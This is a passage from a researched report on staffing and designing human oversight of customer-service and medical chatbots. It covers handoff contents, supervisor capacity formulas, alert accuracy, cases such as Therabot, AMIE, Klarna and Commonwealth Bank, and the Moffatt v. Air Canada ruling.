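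An employee can sometimes respond to an alert without taking over the conversation. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents who work together, includes a "whisper", a short question that the agent puts to an employee while it continues to handle the task. In the example, a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one, so the agent asks the employee which one the customer means. If nobody answers in time, the agent uses a default. The employee doesn't have to read the whole conversation, but the default has to be harmless. An insurance bot that gets no answer about whether to cancel a policy should leave the policy in force.

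### What happens in a handoff

When the supervisor takes over, she needs to find out quickly what the customer wants and what has gone wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum that an agent should pass on:

- the original request, word for word
- a summary of what the agent has done, what it tried without success, and where things stand
- the reason for the handoff, with the evidence for it
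- the saved state of the task, so that the agent can resume after the person has helped
- a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion.

The reason for the handoff is probably the most useful item for a supervisor with several chats open. A reason such as "The customer says the water came through the ceiling, and the policy treats leaks and floods differently" shows her where to look. The suggestion is the riskiest item because automation bias may lead her to accept it without reading the rest.

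Commercial products already pass on much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. The paper finds no check in any of the three that the person receiving the conversation has understood it.

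That check matters because a full history takes time to read while the customer waits, and a summary, though quicker to read, will probably repeat the error if the bot got the customer's problem wrong. A simple remedy is for the employee to begin by restating the problem in a sentence and asking whether she has it right. This takes one message and lets the customer correct both the employee's mistakes and the bot's.

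### Why late handoffs go badly

The Alibaba experiment shows how much the timing of the handoff may matter. Wang and colleagues took each chat that the bot began and compared it with a similar one that a person handled from the start. Customers rated chats from one to five, and the company recorded whether they came back with the same problem within seven days.

| Who or what prompted the takeover | Share of the bot's chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
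|---|---|---|---|
| An alert about a technical limit | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The worker's own judgement | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| An alert about the customer's emotions | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear difference |

Workers repaired technical failures well but emotional ones badly. Alerts about emotions tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. After these alerts, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert, and made fewer attempts to gather information or propose a solution. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers put in less effort because they considered these chats beyond repair.

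The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a late handoff. The program picked out the emotional chats because the customers had become upset, while many customers in the matched chats never did. Some of the upset customers would have given anyone a low rating. The differences in effort are also fairly small. Still, a customer who has explained her problem to a bot four times is plausibly harder to help than one who has explained it once.

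Customers rated chats in which nobody took over from the bot much lower than chats with a person, yet they came back with the same problem about equally often. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the bot's style of communication. An alert triggered only by failed tasks would miss customers who got the right answer but disliked how they got it. For a shop, missing them may be more of a commercial problem than a safety problem.

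Workers who stepped in without an alert did so earlier, and the results were better than after an emotional alert. They could do this only because they had time to look at chats without alerts. A supervisor with more conversations will have less time to do so.

### The capacity formula

Researchers who study robots have worked on a similar question for decades. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The number of robots one person can manage is at most

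neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose one of the insurance bot's chats can run for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of the supervisor's time. While that chat runs, she can give a minute each to nine others, so she can supervise ten chats in total.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on what the deployer considers acceptable. If the insurer wants someone to notice a wrong answer within four minutes instead of nine, the same supervisor can manage only five chats. The insurer can't choose a staffing level first and decide on the quality of supervision later, because the formula already includes a decision about quality.

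Ten is also a best case. It assumes that the chats need help one after another, at perfectly even intervals, and that the supervisor switches between them instantly. In reality two customers will sometimes need her in the same minute. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of nine minutes and one minute:

| Chats per supervisor | Share of time she is busy | Average wait before she can help |
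|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | About 30 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | About 1 minute |
| 10 | 83% | About 2 minutes |

Two minutes may be fine for a question about a claim's status, but not for a customer who reports chest pains.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the supervisor would be below that level with seven chats and slightly above it with eight.

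### Why the real number is lower

Cummings and Mitchell also added a vehicle's waiting time to the formula, so capacity becomes neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. Waiting time includes both the queue for the operator's attention and the time before she realises that anything is wrong. If the insurer's supervisor takes one minute to notice that a chat needs her, her capacity falls from 10 to 5.5.

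They tested this in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the main cause of delay was operators losing track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. This arrangement most resembles a chatbot supervisor who waits for alerts. A 36% cut would reduce ten chats to about six, although a military simulation is only a rough guide to customer service.

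Surges can lower the number much further. The formula treats each conversation as independent, but customers often run into trouble for the same reason. If the insurer's payment page fails and every chat needs help after three minutes instead of nine, one supervisor can manage only four chats. If a storm also brings complicated claims that take three minutes each to sort out, she can manage only two. A supervisor with ten open chats would then be far over her limit, and extra staff usually could not arrive in time. The insurer should decide beforehand how the bot will handle a surge, for example by taking details and promising a reply the next day.

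Joining a conversation midway also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. With a chatbot, the customer may meanwhile act on a wrong answer. If the supervisor has to finish each chat she enters, as at Alibaba, the interaction time is several minutes instead of one. With nine minutes of neglect time and four of interaction, the formula gives just over three chats. Workers in the Alibaba experiment had about 3.1 chats open at once, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because they handled most of those chats entirely themselves and the company's routing system set the number.

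People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common capacity formulas overestimate what people achieve, and that the gap widens as the operator's misjudgement grows. A nervous supervisor who checks every chat after four minutes can manage five chats, even if each could safely run for nine minutes. An overconfident supervisor can appear to manage 15 chats while some go wrong.

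*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, concludes that the largest workable team is always at least as big as fan-out. Its simulated robots surveyed an area, and an extra robot can add to the total work even if it sometimes sits idle. But a customer left waiting is worse off even if the supervisor handles more chats in total. The study also found that the order in which the operator served the robots made a large difference, and this probably does apply to chats. A supervisor who answers alerts by urgency will prevent more harm than one who answers them in order of arrival.

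### What alerts catch and what they miss

Suppose 20 of 1,000 chats will harm the customer unless a person steps in. The monitoring program catches 80% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless chats | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The supervisor looks at 65 chats instead of 1,000. But nobody sees four of the 20 harmful chats, and three in four alerts are false. If she gets used to false alerts and dismisses a quarter of the real ones, a total of eight harmful chats will go ahead.

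The false alerts outnumber the real ones because harmless chats are so much more common, not because the program is bad. Each alert becomes less likely to be real as the bot gets safer. If only two chats in 1,000 were harmful, the same program would raise about 31 false alerts for every real one.

Suppose the insurer makes the program more sensitive, so that it catches 19 of the 20 harmful chats but flags 15% of the harmless ones. The supervisor would be alerted to three more harmful chats but would also get 98 more false alerts. That could be worthwhile if the harm is a missed medical emergency, but may not be if it is a misquoted processing time, so it would make sense to set the sensitivity separately for each subject.

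An audit after the fact is a poor substitute for alerts. If the insurer reads a random 2% of the 1,000 chats, it has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 20 harmful ones. But an audit can find the kinds of harm that the alerts miss. For this, the insurer should sample mainly from chats without an alert. Finding such harm could take a long time, because a 2% sample of these 935 chats has only about an 8% chance of including one of the four harmful ones. Reading chats that came close to triggering an alert may find them sooner, but the sample should also include chats in which the program detected nothing unusual.

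### Do language models know when to ask for help?

The insurer might prefer the bot to raise its own alerts when it is unsure. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this with eight language models on tasks such as approving loans, moderating comments and predicting hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, and the person never makes a mistake, the model should escalate whenever its confidence is below 75%. This follows from the earlier cost threshold for human handling.

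The models escalated at very different levels of accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time at an accuracy of 91%. The larger GPT-5-mini reached that rate only when the accuracy fell to about 53%. Neither the size nor the type of model predicted this threshold. An insurer that switched to another model from the same company could therefore get far more alerts, or almost none, without changing its instructions.

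Most models were also overconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated cases when given no information about its accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Averages can hide large errors in confidence. GPT-5-mini was right 78% of the time and its inferred confidence averaged 80%, but its confidence was 38 percentage points too low for some types of case and 27 points too high for others. A bot like this would send the supervisor easy questions and answer hard ones without her.

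Better instructions helped models choose between acting and escalating. GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 64.7% of cases at first, and in 87.1% when given the relative costs and more room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, improved from 62.0% to 78.8%, but only with both changes together. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the small model to work out the expected cost step by step, after which it made almost no mistakes when each case stated how accurate predictions of that kind were. Without that statement, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

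This suggests that the insurer could measure the bot's error rate for each type of question through audits and give the bot those figures, instead of relying on the bot's own estimates. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tasks were choices between two options, not conversations, and none of the eight models is among today's strongest. An insurer would have to repeat the test with its own bot and customers' questions.

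The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol* has agents record a reason each time they decline to answer, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. If the insurance bot often declines because of conflicting policies, the insurer should rewrite the policies instead of hiring more supervisors.

Software judges emotions less reliably than facts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers and routes them to the right place. Automated and human raters agreed 79% to 92% of the time on fairly objective matters, such as whether the agent's statements were factual, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Alerts for distress will therefore be among the least reliable, which fits the late emotional alerts at Alibaba.

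### Therabot's monitors

Medical trials provide some of the clearest counts of how often supervisors step in. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used it through a smartphone app. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression.

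The bot replied without approval while staff monitored the conversations. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, published in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025, reports two kinds of intervention:

- Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts.
- They corrected the bot 13 times after inappropriate responses, such as medical advice.

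The first kind mostly concerns the patient's condition, and the second kind concerns the bot's behaviour. A safer model might reduce the second kind, but people in a mental health crisis will need help no matter how good the bot is.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages each during the four weeks, or roughly 27,000 in total. Staff intervened 28 times, or about once per 1,000 messages, though this counts only the problems they noticed. One of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson, personally monitored all the messages for problematic responses, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Such thorough monitoring would be hard to copy in a service with 100,000 users. It is also difficult because almost all the messages need no intervention.

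Crisis Now reports that, besides the monitoring, Therabot has three internal guardrails for high-risk chats and tries to provide crisis support if the user keeps talking to it. A monitor may be asleep when someone sends a suicidal message at three in the morning, so the automatic response has to work on its own. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told MedPath that no such system is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care.

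### A doctor watching AMIE live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes much closer supervision. Google's research chatbot AMIE had earlier drafted diagnoses for doctors to approve in a simulation. In this study, it interviewed 100 real patients of a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments and told them about possible diagnoses. A doctor watched each conversation from start to finish over a video call with screen sharing, out of the patient's sight.

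The doctors were to stop the chat in any of four situations: an immediate risk that the patient would harm herself or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end it. They never stopped a chat, but in three cases they made remarks to the patient during or after it. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

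The doctors stopped no chats, which is a good result, but their three remarks are important too. Two dealt with emergencies, where a supervisor is most valuable. An insurer or clinic that counted only stopped chats would conclude that the doctors had contributed nothing. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Even so, two patients raised an excluded concern during the chat, because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss. Screening for safe topics therefore can't depend on what people say at the start.

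The study also doesn't show that one doctor could watch several chats. Supervisors said they mostly observed, which suggests a long neglect time. But each doctor followed a single patient and spoke with her immediately afterwards. With five patients, the doctor who noticed the wrong operation date might have missed it.

The handoff to the patient's own doctor was less reliable than the supervision. That doctor was supposed to read the transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses the doctor reported having had no chance to. The research team sent the documents by email, outside the clinic's record system.

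Brodeur and colleagues describe two less intensive arrangements. The French company Alan has doctors rate each reply from its health chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. This lets one doctor cover many patients, but a patient may act on bad advice before the doctor reviews it. Hippocratic AI's agents hand off to nurses and handle only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis. For most deployers, limiting the bot's tasks is more realistic than assigning a doctor to every chat.

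### Keeping supervision effective

Giving a supervisor fewer conversations helps only up to a point. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when their workload is heavy, but also when it is light, because they become bored and complacent. A supervisor who intervenes once per 1,000 messages is at risk of losing track this second way. Other work between alerts may keep her attentive, but it may also distract her.

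Alibaba's workers supervised the bot while serving their own customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might notice frustrated customers sooner. But they would deal mostly with angry people, which is exhausting, and might gradually forget how to solve the problems themselves. The experiment didn't include full-time supervisors, so this is a reasonable guess.

An insurer could compromise with short supervision shifts, such as an hour of monitoring followed by two hours of ordinary casework. But every change of shift is another handoff. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol* has the outgoing person pass on a summary, the current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policies that apply. Responsibility moves only when the next person accepts the handoff. Without that step, nobody might be responsible for an alert that arrives just after a shift change.

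Better alerts would probably help more than better shifts, because even a rested supervisor can't respond to a problem she doesn't know about. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, warn that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic, and recommend technology that directs the operator's attention. For a chatbot, that means ranking alerts by possible harm and raising them earlier. A customer who rephrases the same question is often already having trouble, and software can detect the rephrasing more easily than it can judge the customer's mood.

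The deployer can test whether this works by adding staged conversations to the queue, just as it would plant errors among drafts. In some, a colleague posing as a customer mentions a danger indirectly, so that the test covers missed alerts as well as slow responses. The deployer should record the time between the first sign of trouble and a person stepping in. It should also run the test at busy times, since a supervisor who responds in 20 seconds on a quiet morning may take five minutes after a storm.

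Some alerts will still go unanswered, so the bot needs a safe way to wait. If nobody responds within a minute, the insurance bot could stop discussing the disputed claim and tell the customer when an employee will contact her, while still helping with everything else. The design would then change from human-over-the-loop to human-in-the-loop for that one question. The customer would wait longer, but the bot wouldn't risk giving her a wrong answer.

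## What does each design cost in time and staff?

Approving every reply costs less than having employees write the replies, but it is slower and more expensive than supervision or audits. Much of the delay comes from drafts waiting for a reviewer, which can take several times as long as the review. Companies that let a bot answer alone report large savings, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and some later brought people back.

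### Why approval takes longer than reviewing

Suppose an insurer has one reviewer who needs 45 seconds on average to check a reply, so she can check 80 an hour. If the bot drafts 60 replies an hour, she is busy 75% of the time and seems to have time to spare. But several drafts may arrive in the same minute, and a difficult one may take her three minutes while others wait. Under the standard model of a queue with a single server, the average time from draft to approval, in hours, is

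1 ÷ (replies she can check per hour − replies that arrive per hour).

At 60 replies an hour, the average wait is 3 minutes, four times as long as the review itself. At 72 replies an hour, it is 7.5 minutes, so a 20% increase in replies makes the average wait two and a half times as long.

| Replies per hour | Share of time one reviewer is busy | Average time to approval, one reviewer | Average time to approval, two reviewers |
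|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 3 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 7.5 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 15 minutes | 58 seconds |

In the model, drafts arrive at random around a steady average rate, review times vary widely, and the reviewer takes drafts in order. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the average delay at 72 replies an hour would fall to about 4 minutes. But real delays can also be longer than in the model, because customers often write in bursts. If 100 drafts arrive in one hour, about 20 are still waiting at the end, and the reviewer needs another hour to clear them even if the rate drops back to 60.

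Some waits are much longer than the average. At 72 replies an hour, about one reply in seven takes more than 15 minutes. The delay also recurs with each reply, so even at the comfortable rate of 60 an hour, a six-reply conversation includes 18 minutes of waiting. The reviewer spends only four and a half minutes working on it.

A second reviewer nearly eliminates the queue, but at 72 replies an hour both reviewers would be idle more than half the time. Large teams can keep waits short without so much idle time. If ten reviewers share a queue of 720 replies an hour, each is as busy as a single reviewer handling 72, but the average time to approval is only about 75 seconds. Queueing is therefore mainly a problem for small deployers and quiet shifts, while a large deployer's main cost is wages. Round-the-clock approval also takes more than four full-time jobs, because at least one reviewer must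 be on duty for all 168 hours of the week, even if hardly anyone writes at night.

More careful checking quickly lengthens the queue. At 60 replies an hour, if the reviewer takes 55 seconds instead of 45 because she opens the policy clause behind each draft, the average time a reply spends in review, including waiting, rises from 3 minutes to 11. Sending fewer replies for approval would be better than asking for quicker checks, since reviewers already miss many errors. If only a quarter of the 72 hourly replies need approval, those take about a minute each and the rest go out immediately.

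### Do AI drafts save staff time?

If AI drafts made employees much faster, a deployer could keep a person in the loop without hiring many more people. The best-known field study in customer service, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), examined a company that gradually gave its support agents an AI assistant. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an early version of the study covered 5,179 agents. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, in this version, agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour.

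A 14% gain means 88 employees can do the work of 100. This saving is worthwhile, but much smaller than companies hope for when they let a bot answer alone. Customers were also happier, and fewer agents quit. The gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, and the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a less favourable field experiment at Alibaba. AI assistance improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. The earlier study concerned technical support for businesses, where conversations are fairly long and complex, so AI assistance may help more there than in a chat about a late parcel. It can also teach weaker agents the methods of good ones, who have less to learn from it. An insurer with experienced staff therefore can't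 count on a 14% gain.

The results for clinicians are weaker still. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compares the median times for replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page with those for replies based on a draft:

| | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Used the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
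| Opened the draft but discarded nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

The median times for the stages need not add up to the median total. Clinicians who used the draft wrote faster but took longer to begin, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so if they used drafts mostly for easy messages, the comparison makes the drafts look more helpful than they are.

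A study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarised by Hu and colleagues, found no gain in speed either. It examined 10,679 replies to patients, and its comparison groups included 70 doctors as contemporary controls. Access to drafts increased the time doctors spent reading, left their reply time unchanged and made their replies significantly longer. Patients therefore had more to read, which could be good or bad depending on what was added. Doctors tended to keep the draft's pleasantries while making substantive edits.

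*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI drafts, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long. That is a good reason to offer drafts to overworked staff, but a deployer that cut staff because employees said the drafts helped could end up with too few people.

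### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is probably the most cited example of replacing support staff with a bot. In February 2024, it published results from the bot's first month, which FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints. Klarna said the bot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents. OpenAI repeats several of these claims, but it supplies the bot's technology, so it is not an independent source.

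The claims are plausible but hard to interpret. Bots tend to get the easier chats, which would have been faster with a person too. A fall in repeat inquiries could mean that the bot solved more problems or that more customers gave up. Split among 700 agents, 2.3 million chats a month would be about one every three minutes for each agent, which suggests that many chats were short or that agents normally handled several at once.

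Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the bot to improve its profit by $40 million, or about $1.45 per conversation if the first month was typical. At the insurer's $500 per error, a rise in the error rate of 0.3 percentage points would cancel that saving. Klarna's typical errors probably cost less, but the saving per chat is so small that a modest rise in errors could still cancel it.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality. According to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, Klarna then began a pilot in which support agents worked remotely and logged in when needed. Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to know that they could talk to a person. His admission is more convincing than the launch figures because it was embarrassing for the company, though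 it is his own assessment rather than an independent measurement of quality.

Klarna kept the bot, and the pilot had only two agents at that point, although some headlines treated the move as the end of Klarna's experiment. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported in July 2026 that the company had resumed recruiting support staff for complex cases. Klarna's total workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, and Siemiatkowski still expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. These totals cover all jobs, so they don't show how many people now answer customers.

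Klarna has since extended its use of AI to customers' own errands. Its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (November 2026) announces a personal assistant that drafts email replies for the customer to approve. Because the customer does the review, this is human-in-the-loop oversight at no staff cost to Klarna. It makes sense here because the customer usually knows what her own email should say, but she couldn't check an answer about Klarna's refund rules in the same way.

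### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said its AI had reduced the number of calls reaching employees. The union replied that calls were increasing, and its *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

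The bank reversed the 45 cuts in August, after the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. This confirms that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not that the bot performed badly. The union reported rising calls, but it was a party to the dispute.

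A company can easily cut too many staff if it counts conversations instead of the time they take. Suppose 67 of every 100 chats are easy and take an employee 5 minutes each, while the other 33 take 15 minutes each. A bot that handles all the easy chats does only 40% of the work. If the company then cut two-thirds of its staff, the remaining employees would have time for about 277 minutes of work but would face 495 minutes.

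By May 2026, Commonwealth Bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that growing use of AI had eliminated hundreds of chat jobs at Nutun, a South African contractor. Capital Brief's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg* reports that one unnamed source put the saving at tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank responded that it had hired more than 140 people in its Australian contact centres since the start of the year, according to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands*.

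The bank therefore reversed 45 job cuts, and later made a much larger reduction elsewhere. A deployer that knew only about the 2025 episode would underestimate how much of its service the bank has automated. The resolution rate still needs an independent check, because a customer who gives up may count as one who needed no help. At Alibaba, where employees could step in on their own judgement, the bot finished only 35% of its chats by itself. The gap between the two rates may come partly from different customers and newer technology, and partly from who decides that a chat needs a person.

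### Companies that kept people in other roles

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer service enquiries, according to IBTimes UK. Ingka retrained many employees as interior design advisers instead of cutting some 8,500 jobs, and its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Not all of that revenue was due to the bot, since the advisers sold the designs and some of the business might have grown anyway. But retraining reduced the risk of a staff shortage, because the company still employed people who knew its customers.

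Bankwest, a subsidiary of Commonwealth Bank, took a different approach from its parent. Bankwest (2026) says its chat platform connects customers with employees supported by AI. Two banks in the same group can therefore reasonably pay for different amounts of human work, though neither has published a comparison of errors or costs.

IBTimes UK also repeats CNBC's claim that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI had a costly reversal. That figure covers job cuts in general, so it is a poor guide to customer service. The two best-known cases, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, suggest that "reversal" can mean anything from restoring a few jobs to abandoning a bot, though both companies kept their bots.

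### What do customers value?

A fast automated answer is better for the customer when she can easily notice a mistake, when a mistake would do little harm, or when delay would be harmful. Meincke and Terwiesch cite password resets and address changes as tasks that a chatbot can do as well as a person for a fraction of the cost. A slower, checked answer is better when she wouldn't notice a mistake and would act on it.

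If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 40% of those errors, approval prevents three errors in every 100 replies. If customers value their time at $20 an hour, the 7.5-minute wait from the queue calculation costs each of them $2.50, or about $83 per error prevented. A second reviewer cuts the wait to 56 seconds and the cost to about $10 per error, plus the reviewer's wages. Either cost is reasonable for an answer about a rejected claim, but too high for one about opening hours. Approval suits email better than live chat because waiting costs customers less if they can do something else in the meantime.

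The low ratings for Alibaba's bot suggest that customers don't judge a service only by whether it solves their problem. Wang and colleagues think the bot's style of communication caused them. If they're right, a better-written bot could come much closer to a person's ratings without anyone approving its replies.

Customers may prefer people partly because of who they think they are talking to. Meincke and Terwiesch note that people may be averse to a chatbot's advice even when they can't tell its answers from a person's. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. A survey that measures only whether people prefer humans can't show how much of the preference comes from this aversion and how much from the quality of the service. In a better experiment, researchers would send customers the same reply, truthfully tell some of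 them that an employee had approved it, and measure whether those customers trusted it more and whether the extra trust was justified.

Customers may be happy to use a bot as long as they can leave it, so access to a person is a separate question. Commonwealth Bank says it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel. Siemiatkowski's promise that a person would always be available rests on the same idea. Both reflect companies' views of what customers want. The Alibaba experiment didn't test the effect of having access to a person, because employees could always take over. A company could test this by showing a "talk to a person" button to a random half of its customers and comparing complaints, abandoned chats and unresolved problems between the two groups. Counting clicks would not be enough, because some customers may try the bot only because the button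 is there, even if they never press it.

Letting customers ask for a person can be expensive. If a bot handles 720 chats an hour and 10% of customers ask for a person for ten minutes each, 12 employees would have to work without a pause, and the insurer would need more than 12 to avoid a long queue. A 40-minute wait after pressing the button keeps customers from an employee almost as effectively as having no button. Regardless of any legal right to reach a person, it would be sensible to give customers asking about sensitive subjects priority over those asking about parcels or opening hours.

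### The designs compared

Meincke and Terwiesch rank their workflows by "touch time", the time an employee spends on a request. It falls when a chatbot drafts replies for approval, falls further when an employee oversees several chatbots, and reaches zero when managers only audit the chats later. Touch time excludes the time spent on those audits and the idle time that keeps queues short. For example, a reviewer who checks 60 replies an hour at 45 seconds each is still paid for a full minute per reply.

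The table uses paid time for this reason. It assumes a ten-minute conversation with six replies. An employee takes 90 seconds to write a reply and 45 to check one, and is busy 75% of the time. A supervisor covers seven chats at once, and an auditor reviews a 2% sample of conversations, spending five minutes on each. These figures are illustrative, but the large differences between the designs would remain even if the figures changed by a fairly big amount.

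| Design | Waiting time for the customer | Paid staff time per conversation | How the cost grows with volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes every reply | A queue for a free employee, then a short wait for each reply | 12 minutes | Almost in proportion to conversations |
| Human-in-the-loop for every reply | About 3 minutes for each reply with one reviewer, less with a large team | 6 minutes | Almost in proportion to replies |
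| Human-in-the-loop for one sensitive reply or action | About 3 minutes, once | 1 minute | In proportion to sensitive requests |
| Human-over-the-loop | None unless a person has to step in, then about 1 minute | 1.4 minutes | One more supervisor for about every seven simultaneous chats |
| Human-out-of-the-loop, with audit after the fact | None | 6 seconds | In proportion to conversations with a 2% sample, hardly at all with a sample of fixed size |

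## Who answers for what the chatbot says?

A deployer generally answers for what its chatbot tells customers, whether or not an employee approved the reply. Human involvement matters more when the chatbot makes or shapes a decision with serious consequences for a person's legal position, money, health, work or access to essential services. Some laws on such decisions apply only if no person was really involved. The design of the oversight also affects what the deployer can prove after something goes wrong.

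### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

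Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for a partial refund in time, and spent months asking for it. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Some accounts, such as McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, present his interpretation as Air Canada's own argument, which makes the defence sound more inventive than it was. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't submit the relevant ones.

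Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means it made a misleading statement without reasonable care, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

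Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development, since the law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. The ruling is also a modest precedent, because small claims rulings of this kind do not bind other courts and neither side had a lawyer to argue the case in depth. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee represented the airline.

It is also unclear whether the case involved AI in today's sense. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot may have sent text that an employee had written, in which case one careful check of that text would have covered every later copy. A language model writes each reply anew, so a single check before launch can't cover everything it will send.

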